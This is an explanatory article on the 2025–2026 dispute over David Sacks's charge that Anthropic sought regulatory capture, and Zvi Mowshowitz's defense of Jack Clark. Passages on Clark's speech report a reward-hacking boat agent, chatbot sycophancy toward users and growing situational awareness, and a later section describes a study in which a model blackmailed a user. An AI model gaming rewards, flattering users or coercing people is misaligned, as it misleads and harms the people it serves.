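# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of Jack Clark against David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

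## Clark's speech and Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence (AI), accused the AI company Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm or industry shapes rules or regulators to serve its own interest over the public's. Sacks was reacting to a speech by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and said the company was frightening people to win regulation that suited it. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, replied in *AI #138 Part 2* that the accusation was false and that Sacks must have known it was.

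Clark was Anthropic's head of policy at the time. He had been a technology journalist and then an early employee of OpenAI, where he worked with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He still wrote a newsletter, Import AI. By May 2026 he was Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and led a new Anthropic Institute, according to one listener's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026).

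Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, was the White House "AI and crypto czar" in October 2025. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he served as a special government employee, a status with a 130-day limit. He has since changed jobs. In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gave his title as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A month later, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) called him the former czar and reported that he was still making the capture charge.

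Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which covers AI in very long weekly posts. He is not neutral in this dispute. He thinks any estimate below 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe is exceptionally low, and in his conference report *Bending The Curve* he called Clark's speech "a great talk". He also criticized Anthropic in that report, writing that its policy team sometimes hedges and sometimes provokes the White House, with little gain from either.

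Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "Doomer" is a usually insulting word for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Mowshowitz avoids the word, while Sacks extends it to AI safety funders and advocates. One of those funders, Open Philanthropy, told Fortune (2025) that it believed technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI also posed unprecedented risks.

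The exchange was quick, though it had a history:

- Mid-2025: Congress considers and drops a moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic lobbies against it; Sacks is on the other side.
- October 3–5: The Curve, a conference on AI, takes place in Berkeley, California. Clark gives the final talk.
- October 13: Clark publishes the text.
- October 14: Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Clark answers on X.
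- October 15: A Bloomberg columnist writes that Anthropic's principles have made it a White House target. Sacks disputes this about a day later.
- Within days: Mowshowitz replies in his newsletter.

### The argument of the speech

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, which co-hosted The Curve, invited AI researchers, officials, academics, investors and journalists. Its announcement, *The Curve 2025* (2025), gave a planned attendance of 250, and its *Reflections on The Curve* put the actual number at about 350. So most of Clark's audience already took AI seriously.

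Clark (2025) began *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* with a childhood memory of seeing creatures in the dark, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he turned on the light. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool, and nowhere near a "hard takeoff", meaning a fast jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by AI improving AI. Clark did not name the spenders. But technology firms had by then put more than $100 million into political committees for pro-AI messaging before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo cited, and anyone on that side of the argument could take the remark personally.

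The optimism in the title is about what the technology will be able to do. Clark's technology optimist expects that people can build AGI, that it may arrive soon and that it will be powerful and confusing, so an optimist can also be very frightened. Clark bases this expectation on scaling, the pattern in which AI systems have kept improving as developers gave them more data and computing power. He had watched this happen since 2012, when a system that used more of both easily won the ImageNet image recognition contest. AlphaGo beat the world's best human at Go after playing the game for the equivalent of thousands of years, and at OpenAI he saw the first GPT language models appear. He described himself as a sceptic by temperament who was persuaded by a decade of such results. He saw no technical obstacle ahead and pointed out that the leading labs were betting on the same forecast, with tens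 of billions of dollars going into AI training infrastructure in 2025 and hundreds of billions to come in 2026.

That argument extrapolates from a trend, and the spending shows only that the labs believe in the trend too. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, offered a rival reading in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), in which AI was making large leaps but still struggling with simple tasks, so it might continue to need human supervision for most work. He thought Sacks held roughly this view and saw gradual improvement in a healthy, competitive market. Albergotti also acknowledged that scaling might continue anyway, with AI eventually learning to improve itself.

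Clark's fear and his optimism both come from the way AI models are developed. He said a large AI model is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers set up the conditions, then run tests to learn what has come out. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the month before, and the model's system card, which reports such tests, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests a model is registering what it is and what circumstances it is in. Clark gave no figures, but compared the situation to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and remarks, with interest, that it is a hammer.

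Clark added a preamble to the published text to say that his case does not depend on Claude being conscious, evidently because someone at the conference had asked. The model may have some awareness of itself, he says, or it may be playing the part of a person in an odd way. Either way, he sees the behaviour as a symptom of something very complex inside the system that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict, and this is what frightens him. His policy ideas would be the same in both cases. This is a sensible approach, because nobody knows how to settle whether Claude is conscious, but researchers can at least work on what these systems do and how well anyone can forecast it.

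Clark's example of a forecast going wrong was nine years old, from a post he and Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016. They had trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for results, and had used points as the reward. The boat was meant to finish the race, but it found a barrel worth a lot of points and circled back to hit it endlessly, bouncing off walls and catching fire. The designers had rewarded the score because it usually goes along with racing well, but the agent found a way to score points without finishing the race. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model being trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful in a conversation.

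"No difference" is a strong claim, since a modern language model, unlike the boat, has learned a great deal about what people want. But Clark gave a current example. He has a friend with manic episodes who sometimes announces that he will sell everything and drive off to start a new life. Clark tells him to go to sleep and see how he feels in the morning, but a chatbot, he suggested, may tell him that he is absolutely right. In the same issue of Import AI, Clark summarised a study from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the user's account mentioned deception or manipulation. People also rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers who train on user ratings a reason to produce more of them.

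The last part of Clark's argument concerns AI that helps to build AI. He described stages a couple of years apart, in which AI was first useless for AI development, then sped up programmers slightly, and by October 2025 was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were writing meaningful pieces of the software that labs would use to train later models. He said explicitly that this was not yet self-improving AI. But he also said that because the system is increasingly self-aware, it will "surely" eventually form its own ideas, separate from its makers', about how it should be designed. Nothing he had told his audience supports "surely", and two sentences later he fell back on the defensible claim that no system does this today and that he cannot rule out that a future one will want to.

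### What Clark asked for

Clark's requests were modest compared with the alarm in the rest of his speech. He wanted people in AI to spend less time pressing their own scenarios on the public, such as bioweapons or self-improving systems, and more time listening to what worries everyone else, including labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He told a story about a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, who had dreamed of honking and screaming at a robot car that would not move. He said the rest of the world deserves a vote on AI.

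He then named three things the public should force AI companies to do, all of them either disclosure or monitoring that leads to it. He said people worried about jobs should make the companies share economic data. People worried about mental health and child safety should make them monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. People who fear misaligned systems, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers and users want, should make them publish details about misalignment. Clark did not mention licences, a pause, limits on training or a new agency, and he named no bill.

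Mowshowitz summed up Clark's request as having conversations and hearing people's concerns. That fairly describes the tone but omits the word "force", which Clark used three times. It also omits the passage that someone who already distrusted Anthropic could most easily read as a plan. Clark said that a wider public debate opens the way to far more drastic policies than a debate among elites, that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis will surely come. Before the crisis, though, Clark wanted to have a transparency regime and unspecified "policy ideas" in place.

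Mowshowitz told his readers to stop and read the whole speech. But 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which was no less critical of Sacks, described it as full of "tortured analogies and self-serving sci-fi speculation".

### Sacks's posts and Clark's answer

Sacks quoted Clark's essay in a post on X on October 14 and added two sentences, both of which Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The first was, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks was accusing the company of planning to use fear to bend regulation to its own advantage.

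Sacks's second sentence makes a causal claim, that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was "damaging the startup ecosystem". Either sentence could be true without the other. A company might scheme for favourable rules but have little effect on what state legislatures pass, or it might influence them heavily out of honest conviction. Clark's speech is also poor evidence for the causal claim, since he did not mention state law in it.

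Sacks's next post came after Dave Lee's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). He denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic, writing, "Nothing could be further from the truth." Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reports that he also pointed to the White House's recent approval of the company's Claude app for government use. Sacks said Anthropic's own strategy had been "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) places the post a couple of days after his first, so on about October 16.

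On Monday, October 20, LinkedIn co-founder and Democratic donor Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company one of the good guys. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025) dates to the same day another post in which Sacks said the real issue was "Anthropic's agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". 404 Media took this to refer to the company's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. Within a week, the complaint had moved from commercial self-interest to hostility towards the president and then to left-wing politics. A company could be guilty of all three, but proving one would do little to prove the others.

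Clark's reply to the first post was so friendly that it read like a sales pitch. In the thread, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he said that Anthropic served more than 300,000 business customers, many of them startups, and that working with them had changed its views on regulation. He argued that simple rules would help the whole industry, especially with a size threshold to exempt small firms. He preferred a federal standard and compared transparency about AI to the labels on food and medicine. Getting this right, he added, would reduce the chance of a heavy-handed reaction like the one that hit nuclear power. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for later federal rules, and he offered to work with Sacks and his team. Clark thus addressed the second sentence of the accusation but wrote nothing about fear-mongering, though he told Bloomberg that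 he found the attack "perplexing" and that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, as The Decoder noted in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei followed on October 21 with a longer statement in the same spirit, listing the company's federal contracts and its support for Trump's AI action plan.

Mowshowitz called Sacks's post lying and fear-mongering, and accused Sacks himself of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that the claims were false "on multiple levels at once" and that he could think of no way someone in Sacks's position could fail to know it. Lying is harder to prove than error, because Sacks could have sincerely believed everything he wrote.

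Three of Sacks's claims need testing: that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture, which includes the charges about state laws and startups; that its fear is a tactic; and that the doomers' predictions have failed. The first two are in his October 14 post, and he had made the third that August. The post's charge of "fear-mongering" still depends on the third claim, because the word implies that the danger is unreal or much exaggerated.

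## Was Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

The best-known account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. For example, he traced the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the 1930s partly to the railroads, which competed with trucking. A government can help an industry by giving it subsidies, fixing prices, curbing substitute products or keeping out new rivals. Sacks's charge concerned the last of these, since he complained of damage to startups.

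Lobbying alone does not amount to regulatory capture, because a rule that a company asks for may still serve the public. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's amount, according to Politico figures that Gizmodo cited. So Anthropic was trying to influence policy, as were OpenAI and many others. To establish capture, Sacks would also have to show that what Anthropic wanted was bad for the public.

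Mowshowitz accused Sacks of a different offence, regulatory arbitrage, which means profiting by doing something under lighter rules than those for close equivalents. He said Sacks wanted AI companies held responsible for none of the harm their systems do, although the people those systems replace are held responsible for the harm they do. This overstates what Sacks said in public. In Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, a machine transcript of the All-In podcast of October 3, 2025, Sacks called for a single federal standard and argued that existing law already covers much of the harm. For example, he said that a mortgage lender that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it uses AI, but that a 2024 Colorado law would also hold the model's developer responsible.

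Mowshowitz has a better case on matters like medical advice, where the law requires a licence for people but not for chatbots. But in the same newsletter he wrote that he was very happy to see AI systems giving medical and legal advice without a licence. Lighter rules for AI are sometimes good for the public, and by his own account they are here.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes that Anthropic caused the wave of state AI bills, that the resulting rules burden startups more than they burden Anthropic, and that Anthropic supports the rules because of that advantage. The charge could still hold if the first assumption were false, since a company can exploit bills it did not cause, but it requires the other two.

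### Who started the state bills

Sacks said on the podcast that legislators in all 50 states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and that 118 had become law. He attributed this "regulatory frenzy" to everyone feeling a need to do something about AI without knowing what. He did not mention Anthropic in that explanation, but eleven days later he held the company "principally responsible" for the frenzy.

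The state law he criticized at most length was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination in decisions such as lending. Anthropic has campaigned about catastrophic risk, so a better test of the charge is the two California bills on that subject, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the earlier one, SB 1047, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* noted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists critics' objections to that bill: new liability for harm caused by AI, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and a duty on cloud computing companies to check their customers' identities.

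Anthropic told the legislature in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. The company asked them not to let the state punish developers for their safety practices before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new agency for frontier models. Lawmakers made both changes. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

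Gizmodo said Anthropic opposed the bill, but that leaves out the August letter. Mowshowitz more accurately says that the company demanded a weaker bill, got one, became mildly positive and never endorsed it. Both changes described here reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered. It would also be odd for a company seeking regulatory capture to ask a state not to create the agency it could have captured.

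In an earlier reply to Sacks, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people who fear AI will kill everyone think Anthropic has largely sold out, because its caution about regulation clearly suits its business. He accepts that commercial interest may influence the company's policy, but he thinks that interest has pushed it towards favouring weaker rules.

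Anthropic's part in SB 53 was larger. Nolan reports that it was the only major AI lab to back the bill, although OpenAI and Meta made approving remarks once it was law. A legislative analysis reproduced in California Compute (2025) lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors. It lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made a version of the accusation that fits this list better. He blamed AI safety groups, which did sponsor the bill, for trying to legislate for the whole country through California.

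Mowshowitz slightly overstated the opposite case when he wrote that Anthropic "had nothing to do with the origin of these bills". Anthropic had no part in sponsoring them, but it helped shape SB 53. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies.

Sacks could draw a more direct causal link from Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium. If Congress had passed it, much of the frenzy would have come to nothing. Amodei objected that the proposal blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative", and said he would still prefer one national standard to a patchwork. But the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *AI #123*, that support for it collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of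 a compromise. Sacks told his podcast audience that Republicans had been too angry with the big technology companies over censorship to support anything that looked like a favour to them. Neither account gives Anthropic the main role, and the 98-vote margin makes it unlikely that Anthropic had one.

### Which firms the rules reach

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Mintz (2025) summarises the main duties. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

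Amodei said the law "is written to exempt" any company with revenue below $500 million, which is not quite right. A California Assembly committee analysis says that frontier developers below that threshold must still provide a less stringent transparency report, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also notes that some of the law's duties apply to them.

Anthropic's own transparency framework, published in July 2025, suggested a lower threshold. It would have covered frontier developers with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research and capital spending of around $1 billion.

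| Type of company | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Startup building a product on another company's model | No duties | No duties |
| Frontier developer with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion in yearly spending | Lighter report, incident reports | Covered, because of its spending |
| Frontier developer with $300 million in revenue | Lighter report, incident reports | Covered |
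| Frontier developer with $7 billion in revenue | All duties | Covered |

The last row uses the annualized revenue Amodei gave for Anthropic in October 2025, which was 14 times the threshold. The two middle rows are awkward for Mowshowitz's defense. A young, well-funded lab that trains its own frontier models is the kind of startup that could displace Anthropic, and Anthropic's proposal would have treated it like an incumbent, while California mostly did not. But very few startups train models on that scale, and a company that builds software on top of Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under either scheme.

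SB 53 also places little burden on the companies it covers, which makes it a poor barrier to entry. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic was then earning roughly every 75 minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general.

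Sacks also objected to the prospect of every state passing its own version of SB 53. He said on the podcast that the law "wouldn't be so bad" if it involved only safety reporting, but he called 50 such laws, with different deadlines, forms and agencies in every state, "a trap for startups". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he told Bloomberg the same thing in December 2025. *Who Regulates AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also argues that fragmented state rules leave startups struggling to keep up with better-funded rivals.

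This is a reasonable argument about laws like Colorado's, which covers businesses that only use an AI model. It is much weaker against copies of SB 53, because their duties would not apply to a startup. Even if all fifty states passed one, the startup would only have to check that it was not covered. SB 53 was the only state bill that Mowshowitz could remember Anthropic endorsing outright. He guessed that the company would oppose most of the others if asked, though he offered no count. He also gave no evidence for his claim that no state law was "substantially" damaging startups, but Sacks had not named any startup that a state law had harmed.

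### Why Anthropic might want them

Mowshowitz thought the idea of seeking regulatory capture by directly opposing Trump's AI adviser was "utterly laughable". Anthropic had made itself unpopular with the White House. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as Nolan recalls, and had criticized the administration for letting advanced chips go to China. By December 2025 he was meeting officials and senators in Washington to try to mend relations, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

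Anthropic's quarrel with the White House is evidence against a plan for federal capture in 2025, because a company that wanted to capture a federal agency would not start by offending the president who appoints the agency's head. But the quarrel is weak evidence about California. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of working through the states, and California does not need the White House's approval to pass laws. A company shut out of Washington might even find the states more attractive.

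Amodei's statement argued that Anthropic had a commercial reason not to harm startups, since it sold to tens of thousands of them and "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This reasoning holds for startups that buy from Anthropic, but some compete with it or help its customers leave. On the same podcast as Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya said his company had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, an open model from China, because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Anthropic would profit from rules that kept such models out. SB 53 does not keep them out, since it lets developers release a model openly if they make the required disclosures.

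Mowshowitz also tried to show that Sacks had contradicted himself, writing that Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a good candidate for a national framework. Sacks's remarks on October 3 were much less favorable. He granted that the law by itself would not be so bad, but called it "just the camel's nose under the tent" and warned that Wiener's allies had 17 more AI bills waiting. Unless Mowshowitz had another remark in mind, he presented grudging tolerance as praise. Wiener did recommend his law as a national standard in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

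### How the rules could favour Anthropic anyway

Sacks can drop the claim about motive and still have an argument. Stigler's theory is about who benefits, and a rule can protect incumbents even if the people who wrote and supported it were sincere. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a 2026 polemic, makes this case against a proposal for independent audits of AI developers by two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan. Their article disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic. Dossier argues that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could absorb the cost more easily than a small rival. It adds that most of the people qualified to do the audits work at those companies or at institutions the companies fund.

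Dossier's example of a victim is a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin. A threshold like SB 53's would exempt such a team from an audit scheme unless it had trained a frontier model. But a legislature can lower the threshold, and California's law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. The computing threshold may also come to cover smaller firms without any amendment, as computing power gets cheaper. These are good reasons to watch the next bill, but they are not evidence that the present one harms startups.

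Anthropic also gains from laws that reward caution because it sells itself as the careful AI company. When it endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that it already published the kind of material the bill required. It worried that without the law, labs might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. A law that holds rivals to this standard protects Anthropic from losing business to less careful competitors and, if the safety practices work, protects the public from them too. By Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so the law mostly binds companies that are already large.

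The same test can be applied to Sacks's side. In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes, and in December he signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" one, as WLF (2026) recounts. The aim was preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Insurance Journal reported that Sacks had championed the order and that it followed months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by Andreessen Horowitz. A company's interest in a policy isn't enough to prove capture, since the policy may also be good for the public, as a single national standard could well be. If it were enough, this order would be a better example of capture than SB 53.

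### The charge returns in 2026

Anthropic greatly increased its political spending in 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into two political committees of its own, aimed at state races. Anthropic had also publicly supported New York's RAISE Act, a law for large frontier developers that the governor signed in December 2025, but so had OpenAI. Anthropic's donation makes it harder to describe the company as a reluctant participant in state politics, as Mowshowitz had in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the candidates' policies would shut anyone out of the market.

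Sacks renewed the accusation in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it. Fortune reported that Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and said Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, eliminating startups and open models as competitors. He argued again on the podcast's August 21 episode that regulation would entrench the incumbents, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

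Amodei replied on X that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training fell below a threshold. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fits this description. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run. He thinks open models solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to pay for the computers.

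Sacks answered that any regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said American models would wait in line for testing and approval while Chinese models would not. This is a serious objection to requiring licences or approval before release, because the wait can delay a small company for months while its money runs out. But under SB 53, a developer publishes its report and releases the model without waiting for permission.

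Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admitted that big chains probably comply more easily than small ones, but thought the public was better off with the rules. His comparison is too favorable to the AI industry, because only a handful of companies compete at the frontier and losing one would matter far more than losing a restaurant. Since Sacks first accused Anthropic, its annualized revenue had also grown to $65 billion, about nine times what Amodei reported in October 2025, so it had far more to gain if a later law created a barrier to entry.

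## Was the fear a tactic?

Sacks did not say what he meant by "fear-mongering", and the word could cover four different accusations:

- Anthropic's leaders call AI dangerous without believing it.
- They believe it but exaggerate for effect.
- They believe it because their colleagues, funders and salaries push them towards it.
- They believe it, and saying so also happens to make them money.

Lying and exaggerating are both dishonest. A biased person may not know they are biased. Someone who profits from an honest belief has done nothing wrong, though outsiders have good reason to check that belief carefully. Most of Mowshowitz's defense is about lying.

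### Does Anthropic believe it?

Mowshowitz collected reactions to Sacks's post from people who follow AI closely. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that it was "obvious they are sincere". Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark simply meant it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that everyone who heard the speech or knows Clark knows it was not deliberate scaremongering. Roon's reaction is the most useful of the three because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. But Roon had also been at The Curve, and all three people are fairly close to the circles that discuss these risks.

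Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so "batshit to normies" without believing it. A ploy to win over legislators would probably have sounded more sober than a talk about a creature in the dark. However, the speech might have been meant to help Anthropic recruit engineers who share the fear. That would only work if many engineers really are afraid, and it would be odd if Clark, who has worked among them for a decade, were pretending.

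Albergotti, who has spent years weighing corporate spin, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But the strongest evidence comes from Sacks himself. In a mid-2025 episode of All-In, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya asked whether Anthropic's circle believed in extinction only when raising money. Sacks replied, "I think they believe it all the time." In April 2026 he said he was "not saying it's not sincere", and that July he listed sincere belief among the company's motives. So Sacks does not accuse Anthropic of inventing the danger, and nobody else in the dispute has produced evidence that it did.

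Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter than Clark in September 2026. The State of AI, a website on the industry, quoted him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Such statements are poor advertising for a company about to sell shares.

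Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. In April 2026 it held back a model called Mythos, which could find software flaws and chain them into attacks, and gave about 40 organizations early access so that they could fix their systems. In StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), a transcript of that week's All-In, Sacks placed the warning about Mythos "more on the legitimate side". Palihapitiya called it "mostly theater". He recalled that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Amodei worked there, over fears of spam and misinformation that later looked absurd.

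Two months before the Mythos decision, Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, points out that the company raised $30 billion in the same month. In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and about 1,300 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

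On All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called* (2026), Sacks called the letter "performative". He said the two leading companies could slow down if they meant it, and predicted that they would not tell investors they planned to. He was largely right about Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's October filing to go public, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

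But the letter had called for an international effort, and a company can sincerely fear a race while thinking that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. That belief is also very convenient for the company. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quoted, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried and calls the company hypocritical because its work makes building AI look acceptable. This serious criticism of Anthropic only makes sense if the fear is real.

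### The fundraising theory

The claim that Anthropic uses fear to raise money came from Palihapitiya, who said in mid-2025 that the company's safety warnings were "pretty coincidental with key fundraising moments". He argued that Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and so need an angle to attract them. He gave no dates and instead suggested putting the theory to a chatbot, which he said would find it "relatively accurate". Sacks said Anthropic might time its press releases this way.

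Mowshowitz called the theory a "zombie lie", one that keeps coming back however often people refute it. He pointed out that Anthropic gave its latest warnings just after closing a funding round, when it already had the money. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had for some time been playing down existential risk in public, "in ways I know them not to believe".

The point about timing does not settle much. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing, so almost any warning it gave would have come shortly before or after a funding round. Palihapitiya's coincidences therefore prove nothing. To test for a pattern, someone would have to list every warning and every round and check whether the warnings cluster before rounds, and neither man did so.

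Mowshowitz's better argument is that Anthropic plays down the risk, although this depends on what he knows of people's private views. It is also unflattering to Anthropic, because a company that says less than it believes is still not being fully honest.

Anthropic's planned share sale in 2026 was a fairer test of the theory, because the company had more reason than ever to please investors. In early September, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) described Anthropic as striking a "commercially friendly note". Its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, while OpenAI sounded more sober about safety. Yet *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei warned that same month that AI might, within a year, be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize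 control of the whole internet.

Anthropic's IPO filing was alarming by Wall Street's standards. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its risk section ran to almost 70,000 words, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But companies have to disclose risks to investors, and they have legal reasons to list too many rather than too few. Mowshowitz complained that existential risk came up only briefly and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". It would be strange for Anthropic to do that in this filing if fear were its main pitch to investors.

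Sacks has a stronger case that Anthropic exaggerates particular dangers. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within a few years. Sacks said that nobody could know anything so specific and Amodei was trying to grab headlines. Mowshowitz also thought the forecast was too aggressive, but he was confident that Amodei believed it, and guessed that Amodei had overestimated how quickly businesses take up new technology. Neither Sacks nor Mowshowitz had evidence to show whether the forecast was an honest mistake or a deliberate exaggeration.

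In 2026 Sacks's favourite example was an Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed a user. He said that the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get this result, and that a year later nobody had seen such blackmail in real use. If he is right about the prompting, the study shows that the model can blackmail someone under pressure, but not how often it will. That makes it a poor basis for a frightening headline, though testers looking for rare failures do have to push a model hard.

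### Krishnan's objection

Sriram Krishnan joined the argument without questioning anyone's honesty. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted at length, he said that many AI safety organizations employ smart people, some of them his friends, who do good technical work. But he thought the organizations lacked humility about their biases and hired people with too narrow a range of views, which tainted the work. He asked how they could preserve its integrity if they were filtering evidence. Roon and Hammond vouched for Clark's sincerity, but that doesn't answer Krishnan's charge of bias.

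Krishnan asked how many of the staff had a p(doom), their estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, below 10%. Mowshowitz replied that 50% would be a better threshold to ask about. He granted that an organization where everyone is above 90% needs a plan for hearing other views, but he also wondered why anyone who saw little danger would want to work there. That is a fair question, but if only worried people apply, agreement among the staff is weak evidence that the worry is justified.

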